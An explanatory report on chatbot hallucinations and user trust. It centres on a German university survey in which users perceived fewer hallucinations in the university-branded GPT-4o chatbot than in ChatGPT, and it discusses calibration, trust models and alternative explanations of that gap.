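# Why Users Underestimate Chatbot Hallucinations: Institutional Branding, Missing Warnings and Measured Error Rates

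## What is compared when users and benchmarks disagree about hallucinations

Users' impressions of how often a chatbot makes things up can differ from test results. In the spring of 2025, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 116 people at a German university who regularly used both ChatGPT and a chatbot the university offers students and staff under its own name. The university's chatbot runs by default on GPT-4o, the OpenAI language model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. These users had noticed fewer invented facts in the university's chatbot than in ChatGPT, but it gave more false answers when the researchers put a small set of test questions to both systems.

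Whether the users were mistaken depends on what they were reporting and on what the test counted, which are different things.

### Hallucinations and where they come from

A hallucination is chatbot output that sounds plausible but is false, or that does not match its source or the user's input. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A reader who did not know the right date would have had no reason to suspect any one of them.

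A language model learns from a large body of text which strings of words are likely. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. If a person's birthday hardly appears in the training text, the model has little to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues derive that, after the first stage of training, a model should hallucinate on at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for admitting ignorance. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune their models to such tests reward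 guessing.

Access to a search engine reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*).

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that leading models without search tools still get simple factual questions wrong, but they propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. Under their definition, a wrong birthday offered as a guess would not count. This report uses the broader, more common definition, which includes hedged errors. The difference matters when users and tests disagree, because a test may count a hedged error that a user dismissed as a fair guess.

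### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

| Quantity | What it captures | Form a result might take |
|---|---|---|
| Measured hallucination rate | The share of answers that judges mark as hallucinated, on a stated set of questions under stated conditions | 6 of 15 answers |
| Hallucination recognition | A model's ability to tell hallucinated text from correct text when asked to judge it | 70% of texts labelled correctly |
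| User detection | A person noticing that a particular answer is hallucinated | 3 of 10 planted errors noticed |
| Perceived hallucinations | How far users say they have noticed a chatbot inventing or distorting facts | 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 |

A measured hallucination rate applies to a particular product doing a particular task. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three tools on the same documents and queries. It found hallucinations in 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Google's Gemini, and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, another Google tool, which ties its answers to the user's documents with explicit citations. The counts are small, so judging a few answers differently would close much of the gap. A model can also have a low rate because it often declines to answer. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question on which it was uncertain would reach zero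 hallucinations but be useless.

Hallucination recognition is a skill of the model, not of its users. Hannig and colleagues measured the hallucination rate with TruthfulQA and recognition with HaluEval. The two are loosely related. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model confuses valid and false statements when the probabilities it assigns are used to classify them. Poor recognition therefore implies many false outputs, but a model with good recognition may still produce many.

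Users can be poor at detecting errors even when they are looking for them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions. The score was the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer received the higher probability, so chance would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, but errors won't necessarily be easier to detect in better models, since those that remain may be harder to spot.

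Perceived hallucinations depend on all of this and on memory. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), who built a questionnaire for this kind of judgment in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that users cannot report an error they did not detect, so a system that is wrong in undetectable ways will get good ratings. Suppose someone gets a hundred answers from each of two chatbots. Chatbot A makes twenty errors, of which the user catches two, and chatbot B makes ten, of which the user catches five. The user will truthfully report that B makes up more, although A is wrong twice as often.

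Which hallucinations users notice also depends on how they look for them. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Slightly under half of the usable comments described some form of checking. The rest described an impression, such as that an answer was illogical or far too long. Two students said they could not identify hallucinations at all. One student asked for a scientist's biography, received a detailed account with dates and achievements, and discovered only by looking online that some of it was invented.

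### Calibration, and two ways to get it wrong

Calibration is the fit between what users believe about a system and how it performs. The idea comes from research on how operators of automated machinery decided when to rely on it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits the term "trust calibration" to John Lee and Katrina See. Trusting a system more than its performance warrants, called overtrust, leads people to misuse it, while trusting it too little, called undertrust, may keep them from using a helpful tool. Hannig and colleagues apply the idea to hallucinations by asking whether users' impressions of a chatbot's errors match its actual tendency to make them.

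Some researchers require more than a match between trust and trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) defines calibrated trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If a student trusts a chatbot only because the university crest is at the top of the page, that trust would not be calibrated under this definition, even if the chatbot were very accurate.

People can misjudge error rates in two ways, and what a study can show depends on which one it examines. Absolute miscalibration means misestimating a single system's error rate, such as believing that 5% of its answers are wrong when 20% are. A reversed ranking means thinking the worse of two systems is the better one.

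Users can rank chatbots in the wrong order without underestimating their error rates, and can underestimate the rates while ranking them correctly. If two chatbots are wrong 10% and 20% of the time, a user who estimates 2% and 5% has the order right but overtrusts both, while a user who estimates 40% and 30% has the order backwards but trusts both too little. The German data suggest that users reverse the ranking, but this does not establish that they underestimate the error rate of the university's chatbot, and they may even overestimate it.

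To show that users are miscalibrated in absolute terms, a study must measure their beliefs and the model's performance on the same scale. Steyvers and colleagues did this by asking participants how likely each answer was to be right, when the researchers already knew which answers were. They grouped the answers by stated probability, compared each group's average probability with its share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly believed the models were more accurate than they were. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were uncertain, and participants used to easier questions would naturally guess too high.

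A user who correctly believes that one in five of a chatbot's answers is false may still have no idea which ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

Most surveys do not ask for probabilities. Hannig and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with statements such as one saying that the chatbot "makes up facts that do not correspond to reality". Strong agreement might rest on one memorable invention or on fifty small ones, so a 4 on this scale cannot be converted into a percentage of answers. The share of people who agree is not an error rate either, because it depends on the statement they are given. In the study by Müller and colleagues,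 raters judging the same sessions agreed in 22.8% of evaluations that the model frequently generated false information, and in 43.8% that it presented false information in a confident and misleading way.

Attempts to give such scores an absolute meaning do not solve this problem. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) used surveys about facial recognition and biometric payment to match scores on a trust questionnaire to phrases such as "I mostly trust it", and they suggest that complete trust may be a sign of overtrust. The phrases make a score easier to interpret, but they are also self-reports, and the comparison did not include how well the systems worked. *CRiDiT* (2026) cautions more generally that when one side is measured with objective metrics and the other with subjective proxies, an apparent gap may come from incompatible measurements as much as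 from real misjudgment.

Agreement scales can still support a comparison. If the same people rate their agreement with the same statements about two systems, their answers rank the systems, and that ranking can be compared with a test's. Müller and colleagues likewise recommend reading their scores as relative indicators. Some studies can therefore show only that the ranking is reversed. The two rankings must also concern the same thing. If people use one chatbot to polish their prose and the other to look up facts, they may see fewer hallucinations from the first because they gave it fewer chances to hallucinate. A test made of factual questions would not reflect that difference.

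### Doubting, checking and relying

Noticing a possible error is also different from acting on it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often treat as the same thing. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision or action, and overreliance is relying on a wrong answer.

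A student might ask a chatbot for the thesis deadline and get last year's date. The student doubts the answer and checks the department's website, but the page hasn't been updated and shows the same date, so the student plans around it. A survey that measured only doubt or checking would count this student as a careful user, despite the overreliance.

Frequent checking does not mean low trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports a survey in which 68% of participants said they always verify factual content. Many described this as a habit, including some who said they usually trust the chatbot. Vigilance means being ready both to doubt a system and to check it during use, and there is little evidence on it. Of the eighteen studies that Blanchard and colleagues classified, nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. Claims that a design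 makes people more skeptical therefore often rest on a change in their final decisions.

### How an organization puts its name on a bought-in model

Most universities and public agencies can't afford to train a large language model, so they rent access to one and build their own service around it. Institutional framing is the presentation of a chatbot as an organization's own service through its name, logo, login or website. A cue is anything a user can perceive and use to judge the system, such as a logo, a citation or a warning. Blanchard and colleagues note that the effect of a branded interface on users' calibration remains understudied.

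Hannig and colleagues describe such a service in four layers. Users see the front end, the web page with its colors, menus and notices. The back end handles each request and can add a system prompt, a standing instruction sent to the model with the user's words. A programming interface connects the service to the provider, whose model writes the answer. The German university controls only the front end and the back end. Its default model, GPT-4o, runs in Microsoft's cloud, in a data center in Sweden.

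The university did not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material). It fixed the system prompt to one short sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. It also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, to 0, so the model almost always picks the most likely word. The interface carries the university's name and visual design and shows how much of a monthly usage allowance is left. It has no in-chat warning that answers may be wrong, whereas ChatGPT displays one below the text box.

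Only some of these choices can change the chatbot's answers. A logo has no effect on the model's output, but a different temperature or system prompt may, and having the system retrieve passages from an organization's own documents can change the answers a great deal. ChatGPT could also search the web and read uploaded files, which the university's chatbot could not. Two products built on GPT-4o can therefore answer the same question differently, and they may not hallucinate equally often.

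## Theory: how a logo or a missing warning could change what users notice

A university crest may change how people read a chatbot's answers. Psychologists have long studied how people judge qualities they cannot see, such as honesty or intelligence, from signs they can see. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies this work to AI systems in its Trustworthiness Assessment Model. Hannig and colleagues drew on this model to predict that users would notice fewer hallucinations in the university's chatbot than in ChatGPT.

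### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness is how well it meets a particular user's standards for a particular task, so it depends on the user as well as the system. A novice might reasonably trust a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better than that unaided might require 95%. Users cannot observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they estimate it from cues. This estimate is their perceived trustworthiness.

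Schlicker and colleagues name four conditions for an accurate estimate. Relevance is how closely a cue tracks actual trustworthiness, and availability is whether the user has access to the cue. Detection is whether the user notices it, and utilization is how the user interprets and weighs it. A failure in any of them can make the estimate inaccurate. The quality of a model's training data is relevant to its accuracy, but users may have no way to learn about it. If the developer described the data behind a faint link, the cue would be available but many users would miss it. Those who found it might still misread it.

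A university's logo is always on the chatbot's screen, and everyone at the university recognizes it. But it is little evidence of accuracy, because a university can put its logo on a good chatbot or a bad one. Schlicker and colleagues make a similar point about human-like design, which developers can give to any system, whatever its abilities. They also suggest that people who know little about a system may take a popular company's logo as a sign of high accuracy.

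A logo may also suggest that somebody else has already checked the chatbot. Schlicker and colleagues call a cue primary if it comes from the system itself, such as a wrong answer, and secondary if it comes from another person's or organization's assessment, such as a certificate or a colleague's recommendation. Secondary cues save effort, and most people lack the expertise to assess a system themselves, but the assessor may have used different standards from the user's. The German university's service keeps chats out of model training and processes data within the EU, so its crest is a fairly good sign of privacy. A student could mistake it for a sign that the answers are accurate, which is a separate standard.

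That student isn't necessarily careless. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment from a justified one, which properly uses the cues available to the person. Someone who has never received an answer they could recognize as false, and who has good reason to think the university vets its software, may be justified in believing that the chatbot rarely invents facts. The belief could still be wrong, and better cues would be the remedy.

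The model is conceptual, and Schlicker and colleagues present no data to test it. They also acknowledge that people may not know which cues they used. Asking users whether the logo influenced them would therefore be a poor test of whether it did.

### Older roots: the lens model and trust in automation

The distinction between what a cue reveals and how much people use it comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. In the model, cues lie between the thing a person wants to judge and the person's judgment of it. A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it relates to the truth, and its utilization is how strongly it relates to the judgment. Achievement is the correlation between judgment and truth.

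Kenneth Hammond showed in 1955 how to measure all three. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and found a median correlation of 0.47. From the same data, he could also calculate how well each cue tracked IQ and how heavily each psychologist relied on it.

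Comparing two chatbots cannot show how well a university logo predicts accuracy. Hammond had 78 patients, but with only two chatbots, every feature that differs between them (the logo, the warning, the colors) would seem to predict any difference in accuracy perfectly. A cue's validity also depends on the environment. A logo would be a good sign of accuracy if universities offered only chatbots that had passed a strict accuracy test, and a poor one if they chose by price and data protection. The view that a logo is a weak sign of accuracy therefore rests on an assumption about how institutions choose their chatbots, which is plausible but could be false in some places.

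Research on automated machinery helps explain why people might give a logo so much weight. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, describes three kinds of information on which people base their trust: what a system does and how reliably it does it (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). People also infer one kind from another. A student who knows nothing of a chatbot's record may reason that the university means well, so it must have set up the chatbot with care, and the answers must mostly be right. Trust can begin this way even with industrial machinery. In work by Muir and Moray that the review cites, operators who received a written description of a system's purpose started out with high faith in it.

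Hannig and colleagues give reasons to expect people to trust the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT. The university has little commercial motive, users can contact a person for help, and the university's website explains the system. These reasons concern purpose and process, not performance. Users could therefore trust the university's chatbot more without expecting it to give fewer false answers, so a higher trust score would not by itself explain why they noticed fewer false answers.

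### From errors to reports

The less accurate of two chatbots may get fewer reports because its users miss more of its errors, and a formula shows when this happens. Let *h* be the hallucination rate, *d* the chance that a user notices a hallucination, and *f* the chance that the user wrongly suspects a correct answer. Hallucinated answers make up a share *h* of the total, and the user notices a fraction *d* of them, which gives *h·d*. Correct answers make up the remaining 1 − *h*, and the user suspects a fraction *f* of those. The share of answers that the user would report as hallucinated is the sum:

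reported share = *h·d* + (1 − *h*)·*f*

Suppose that users never suspect a correct answer, so *f* = 0. In an invented example, one chatbot is wrong in 20 of 100 answers and its users notice 30% of the errors, so they report 6. Another is wrong in 15 of 100 and its users notice 60%, so they report 9. The less accurate chatbot gets fewer reports. At these error rates, the ranking reverses whenever its users notice errors less than three quarters as often as users of the other chatbot, which means less than 45% if the others notice 60%. When the two error rates are closer, a smaller difference in detection is enough to reverse the ranking.

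False suspicion can have a similar effect. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong in 10 of 100 answers, and users of both notice half the errors, or 5. If a warning under one of them leads its users to also suspect 5% of the 90 correct answers, their reports rise from 5 to 9.5, although they catch no more errors. False suspicion matters more as models improve. With a hallucination rate of 2%, a detection rate of 50% and a false suspicion rate of 2%, users would report about three answers in a hundred, and two of the three would be correct. A chatbot without a warning may therefore get fewer reports because its users miss more errors, or because they raise fewer false alarms.

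### The causal chain, premise by premise

Hannig and colleagues propose that the university's design choices lower *d*. In their account, users take the logo as a sign that the university approves of the chatbot. That approval, or the lack of a reminder that answers may be wrong, makes users less vigilant, so they detect and report fewer hallucinations. Hannig and colleagues state that their study did not test these mechanisms experimentally, so each premise needs support from elsewhere.

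**Branding signals approval.** In an earlier paper on the study's design, Hannig and colleagues argued that users take a university logo to mean that the chatbot is "reliable and infallible". The later paper claims only that users see the system as university-approved, which is easier to believe, since students know that even the university library holds books with mistakes in them. Both papers cite research in which the logos of reputable companies made mobile systems seem more credible, but a system can seem credible in general without seeming unlikely to invent a reference. The menu for choosing among models is a competing cue, because anyone who opens it can learn that the university did not build them.

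**University approval or a missing reminder could make users less vigilant.** The logo and the warning are separate possible causes, because a university could keep its logo and add a warning. In the German case they changed together, since the university's chatbot has a crest and its only warning is on the login page, not in the chat. A logo would change what users believe about the chatbot, but a warning might only remind them of something they already know. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, in which 82% of those who used language models already knew about hallucinations. For them, a warning would have to work as a reminder at the right moment, and people may stop noticing a reminder that never changes.

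The evidence that trust lowers vigilance comes mostly from studies of machinery. Lee and See report that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occasionally occur. If the same happens with chatbots, a mistaken first impression could last a long time, because the people who hold it are the least likely to come across evidence against it. But the same review also describes an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation in general detected more of the automation's failures. In one condition, they detected 53.4%, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. A general tendency to trust machines differs from trust in one branded chatbot, but the result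 suggests that more trust may not always mean less detection.

**Less vigilant users seem likely to catch fewer errors when they are busy.** Lee and See describe experiments in which people monitoring reliable automation caught almost all of its failures if they had nothing else to do, but were poor at detecting them if they had other tasks. A student writing an essay with a chatbot's help is more like the people with other tasks.

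Vigilance makes a difference only for some errors. Even an inattentive reader will notice a reference to an article from the year 2050, and attention alone will not expose a plausible but wrong birthday. A logo or a missing warning can therefore have a large effect on detection only if many errors are of middling difficulty or if users change how often they check. When Ryser and colleagues asked people who had encountered hallucinations how they recognized them, more than half pointed to poor content, such as inconsistent or simply wrong answers. This suggests that many of the hallucinations people report were fairly conspicuous, the kind that vigilance affects least.

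**Lower detection leads to fewer reports.** This follows from the formula if users remember what they noticed and everything else is equal, including false suspicion and the number and kind of questions. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of users were not sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One said they had not noticed any but could not rule out having been affected. People in this position may base their survey answers on their general opinion of the chatbot.

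### Other routes to the same reports

That last possibility is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality affects how people judge others. Users might notice the same number of errors in both chatbots at the time, then recall fewer from the one they like. Other explanations do not involve the logo or the warning. The table shows what each explanation predicts about checking.

| Explanation | What differs between the chatbots | Expected checking |
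|---|---|---|
| Lower vigilance | Users detect a smaller share of the university chatbot's errors | Users check a smaller share of its answers, even on the same task |
| Halo effect on memory | Users notice errors equally but remember fewer from the university's chatbot | No difference |
| False suspicion | ChatGPT's warning makes users doubt correct answers | Users check ChatGPT more, but many of the extra checks find nothing wrong |
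| Different tasks | Users ask ChatGPT more factual questions | Users check ChatGPT more overall, but equally on the same task |
| Different exposure | Users get more answers from ChatGPT | Users check the same share of answers, but more answers in total |
| Real difference in accuracy | The university's chatbot hallucinates less | No difference at first, then less checking of the university's chatbot as users learn that it is reliable |

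The different-tasks explanation has some support. Hannig and colleagues found that, among people who used both systems, 67% used ChatGPT to search for information and 53% used the university's chatbot for this. Tasks also affect how much risk people see. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey used a chatbot only to shorten or rearrange their own sentences, and used the result only if they liked it.

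Exposure differed too, because the same people used ChatGPT more often. Someone who notices one error in every fifty answers will have noticed one after fifty answers and ten after five hundred. If asked whether they have "noticed" a chatbot making things up, they may agree more strongly after ten errors than after one, even though the rate is the same.

The chatbots could also differ in accuracy. Hannig and colleagues thought that the temperature setting of 0 might reduce hallucinations, although their benchmark test suggested the opposite. A real difference in accuracy could be mistaken for an effect of lower vigilance, because people who have learned from experience that a chatbot is reliable have good reason to check it less. Researchers who found that users checked the university's chatbot less often would still need to measure accuracy on the questions those users ask before calling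 them complacent.

Equal checking would not rule out an effect either, because users might read the university chatbot's answers less critically while looking up just as many of them. Users in the German survey reported no significant difference in cautious behavior between the systems. This finding does not support the causal chain, and it counts most against the version in which a logo or missing warning leads users to verify less.

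### Trust transfer, and the opposite prediction

Trust transfer is the idea that people extend their trust in an organization to the systems it offers. It fits the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, in which people often trust a system because they trust the people and institutions that assessed it. Hannig and colleagues cite research by Nordheim and colleagues in which customers' trust in a company's service chatbot depended on their trust in the company.

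If trust transfer explains why people trust the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT, the gap should be widest among those who trust the university most, and people who distrust the university should trust its chatbot no more than ChatGPT. Hannig and colleagues predicted this pattern but did not find it.

Trust transfer may be weaker than it sounds. Lee and See note that employees' trust in a supervisor and their trust in the organization depend on different things. They also describe operators who saw one automatic controller fail but still trusted similar controllers that worked independently. A student might likewise trust the university to mark exams fairly but doubt its IT department.

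People may also expect more of an official service and so notice its errors more. Lee and See report that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they discover that it isn't, and that a gap between what people expect and how automation behaves can undermine trust even when it performs well. A wrong deadline from the university's own chatbot might therefore annoy a student more than the same mistake from ChatGPT, and the student would probably remember it longer. The logo would then increase perceived hallucinations.

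Both predictions could be right at different times. High expectations can't lead to disappointment until users notice an error, which may take longer if they trust the chatbot. Reports of errors from an official chatbot might therefore stay low for months, then rise sharply after an obvious mistake. The German university introduced its chatbot at the end of 2024 and ran the survey from March to May 2025, so even the earliest users had known it for only about half a year. Some may not yet have come across an error that would lower their expectations.

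## A university survey: fewer hallucinations noticed in the university's own chatbot

Hannig and colleagues tested their predictions by surveying people who already used the chatbots for work or study, and presented the results in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The survey opened on March 3, 2025, at a large public university in Germany, and 526 students and employees took part. As predicted, people who used both chatbots reported fewer hallucinations from the university's, but they did not report being less careful with it. The researchers did not vary the logo or the warning, so other differences between the two chatbots could also explain the result.

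### The participants and the two chatbots

The researchers advertised the survey on the chatbot's landing page, in departmental messages, on flyers, and through the university's news site and social media. Participants were asked about a chatbot in detail only if they used it at least once a month. By that standard, 116 participants used both chatbots, 217 used only ChatGPT, 70 used only the university's, and 123 used neither.

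The main results come from the 116 people who used both chatbots and answered the same questions about each. Some people readily agree with any statement or are quick to suspect mistakes, but they tend to do so for both chatbots, so comparing each person's two answers removes much of this variation between people.

These 116 people were not typical of the university or of the survey's participants. Half of all participants were students, but only 22 of the 116 were. Most of the others were research staff (52) or administrative staff (35). The main results are therefore mostly about employees and are weak evidence about how students judge a chatbot.

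Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o by default, but during the chat only ChatGPT showed a permanent warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. About 87% of the 116 respondents used the free version of ChatGPT.

The university's chatbot was also new. It had 4,636 users when the survey began and 5,593 when it ended, so some participants may have used it only briefly.

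### The predictions and the questions

Hannig and colleagues preregistered the study, which means that they recorded their hypotheses in advance and could not adjust them to fit the results. Hannig and colleagues had also set out the hypotheses in a paper written before the survey began. They predicted that, compared with ChatGPT, users would:

- trust the university's chatbot more, especially if they trusted the university
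- behave less cautiously toward hallucinations when using it
- report fewer hallucinations from it.

They also made predictions about privacy and about attention to energy use.

Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Three statements measured perceived hallucinations, which the paper calls "experienced hallucinations". The researchers adapted two of them from a questionnaire about AI in travel planning and based the third on a published definition of hallucination. Their example begins with "I have noticed" and mentions no time period, so a participant could be thinking of last week or two years ago.

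Three more statements measured cautious behavior. They covered whether people consider the importance of factual accuracy before using a chatbot, check its answers, and adjust their prompts to get more reliable ones. The statement about checking reads "I check important information from ChatGPT responses through external sources", with the other chatbot's name replacing "ChatGPT" in the other version.

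The survey measured trust in each chatbot with four statements, including "I trust ChatGPT", and trust in the university with three, including "My university will safeguard my interests." The researchers reminded participants to think only of their work or studies when they answered.

### What users of both chatbots reported

The table gives the average ratings, both for people who used the two chatbots and for people who used only one.

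| Measure | Used both (116): university's chatbot | Used both (116): ChatGPT | Used only the university's chatbot (70) | Used only ChatGPT (217) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Trust in the chatbot | 3.60 | 3.08 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Cautious behavior | 4.18 | 4.13 | 4.29 | 4.10 |

People who used both chatbots perceived more hallucinations in ChatGPT, by an average of 0.62 points. This average was 0.72 times as large as the typical spread of the differences between people (Cohen's *d* = −0.72). If those differences followed a bell curve, roughly three quarters of the participants would have given ChatGPT the higher score. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), even after the researchers corrected for testing six hypotheses.

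Both averages were above 3, the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned toward agreeing that they had noticed hallucinations even from the university's chatbot.

Participants trusted the university's chatbot more, and this difference was about as large (3.60 against 3.08, *d* = 0.73). They also had fewer privacy concerns about it (2.38 against 3.61), and it does have stronger privacy protections. They found the two chatbots about equally useful, so they did not rate the university's higher on everything.

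The prediction about trust in the university failed. People who trusted the university more also trusted both its chatbot and ChatGPT more. Each extra point of trust in the university was associated with about 0.27 more points of trust in ChatGPT and 0.34 more in the university's chatbot, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Hannig and colleagues suggest that some people may be more trusting in general. The result is only moderate evidence against the idea that people extend their trust in the university to its chatbot, because a sample of 116 could miss a modest effect.

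### People who used only one chatbot

Hannig and colleagues also compared the 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with the 217 who used only ChatGPT. The difference in perceived hallucinations was smaller (3.40 against 3.75, *d* = −0.36) but still statistically significant. The difference in trust almost disappeared (3.33 against 3.27, p = 0.59). Leaving out people who paid for ChatGPT changed both results only slightly.

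The gap in noticed hallucinations fell from 0.62 points on the scale to 0.35 among people who used only one chatbot, a drop of a little less than half. The corresponding values of *d*, −0.72 and −0.36, are not directly comparable because the researchers divided one by the spread of each person's differences and the other by the spread between people. Some or all of the fall could be chance, because the estimate for people who used only one chatbot is imprecise. The published figures are compatible with a gap of about 0.07 to 0.63 points. The fall in the trust gap, from 0.52 points to 0.06, is much harder to explain by chance.

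Answering about two chatbots side by side may exaggerate the difference between them, which could explain the fall. Someone who has just rated the university's chatbot may rate ChatGPT by comparison, while people who answered about only one chatbot weren't prompted to make that comparison. The trust ratings fit this explanation, because people who used both chatbots gave the university's a higher score, and ChatGPT a lower one, than people who used only one.

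Self-selection could produce the same pattern. People who doubt ChatGPT have more reason to try another chatbot than people who are happy with it, and they may adopt the university's for some of their work while keeping ChatGPT for the rest. Many of those who use both would then have distrusted ChatGPT before they tried the university's chatbot, and the logo might not have contributed to their lower trust in ChatGPT.

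Comparing people who used only one chatbot does not avoid self-selection either, because they also chose which one to use. An employee who caught the university's chatbot inventing a reference may have gone back to ChatGPT and would then count as a ChatGPT user. The 70 people who used only the university's chatbot may have stayed with it because they had noticed few errors.

The difference in perceived hallucinations appears in both comparisons, so it probably isn't just a result of asking people to rate two chatbots in a row. The difference in trust might be, because people who used only one chatbot trusted it about equally, whichever it was. Those who used only the university's still reported fewer hallucinations, which is hard to explain by greater trust, at least as the survey measured it. Something else, such as the missing warning or differences in what people used the chatbots for,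 may therefore account for at least part of the gap.

### Did users pay less attention?

Hannig and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the university's branding and the missing warning made users less alert. They point to their benchmark test, in which the university's chatbot gave more false answers than ChatGPT. If users received at least as many false answers from the university's chatbot but noticed fewer, lower alertness would be a natural explanation.

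The survey did not find that people take fewer precautions with the university's chatbot, which might be expected if this explanation is right. People who used both chatbots scored slightly higher for cautious behavior with the university's (4.18) than with ChatGPT (4.13), though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). People who used only the university's chatbot also scored a little higher than people who used only ChatGPT (4.29 against 4.10).

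The small sample probably doesn't explain why this prediction failed. The researchers planned for about 250 people who used both chatbots and got 116, and they acknowledge that they may have missed small effects. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect on caution runs from −0.06 to 0.30, where negative values mean less caution with the university's chatbot. The data are therefore compatible with at most a tiny decrease in caution, as the survey measured it.

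The survey's measure of caution is a more serious problem. Cronbach's alpha, a common test of a questionnaire scale, is high when people who agree with one statement in the scale tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The scale for perceived hallucinations reached about 0.8, but the one for cautious behavior reached only 0.40, and removing any one statement barely raised it.

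A low alpha may mean that people answered at random or that the statements describe separate habits. Someone may check every reference, for example, but never think of rewording a prompt. Separate habits seem more likely here, because the published averages and spreads imply that people's caution scores for the two chatbots correlated at about 0.8, which would be very unlikely if they had answered at random. If the habits are separate, the average of the three statements could hide a change in one of them. People might check the university's chatbot less but word their prompts more carefully, and their score might stay the same.

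The scores were also high for both chatbots, perhaps because people know they are supposed to check. If employees used the university's chatbot for more important work, they had more reason to be careful with it, which could have hidden an effect of the logo or the missing warning.

To explain the mismatch, Hannig and colleagues also suggest that the interface may have made users less likely to notice errors intuitively, for example by sensing that an answer looks wrong, without affecting deliberate habits such as looking things up. An employee might check every important figure from either chatbot but read the rest of the university chatbot's answers less critically. That employee would report being equally cautious with both chatbots but noticing fewer hallucinations in the university's.

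This is plausible, since many of the engineering students surveyed by Shoufan and Esmaeil relied on an impression instead of checking. But Hannig and colleagues proposed the distinction after seeing the results, and they did not measure intuitive noticing separately. Their only evidence that intuitive noticing fell is the lower number of reported hallucinations, which is the result they are trying to explain. A better test would show people the same errors in both interfaces, without letting them look anything up, and count how many they notice.

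The survey offers little support for the idea that trust makes people careless. People who trusted a chatbot more were hardly any less cautious with it, with a correlation between trust and caution of −0.06 for the university's chatbot and −0.05 for ChatGPT. An unreliable scale makes correlations look weaker than they are, but a standard correction would strengthen these only to about −0.1.

People who trusted a chatbot more reported fewer hallucinations from it (−0.36 for the university's chatbot and −0.23 for ChatGPT). This could be because trusting people notice less, or equally because people who have caught a chatbot making things up stop trusting it.

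### A good opinion of the chatbot in general

The survey also provides some weak evidence of a halo effect, in which users report fewer hallucinations from a chatbot because they like it better. People who worried more about a chatbot's privacy also reported more hallucinations from it, with a correlation of about 0.3 for each chatbot. Where a chatbot stores its data has no obvious connection with how often it invents facts, but a user's overall impression of the chatbot could influence both answers. Alternatively, people who are wary of technology in general might both worry more about privacy and report more hallucinations.

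A US survey suggests that a good reputation for privacy does not always extend to accuracy. For *Privacy Perceptions in the Use of ChatGPT Across Different Contexts*, Yang, Wang and Schaub surveyed 260 students, staff and faculty at the University of Michigan, which has its own AI tools. Participants rated university tools higher on privacy, transparency and ethics but preferred commercial tools for their accuracy and efficiency.

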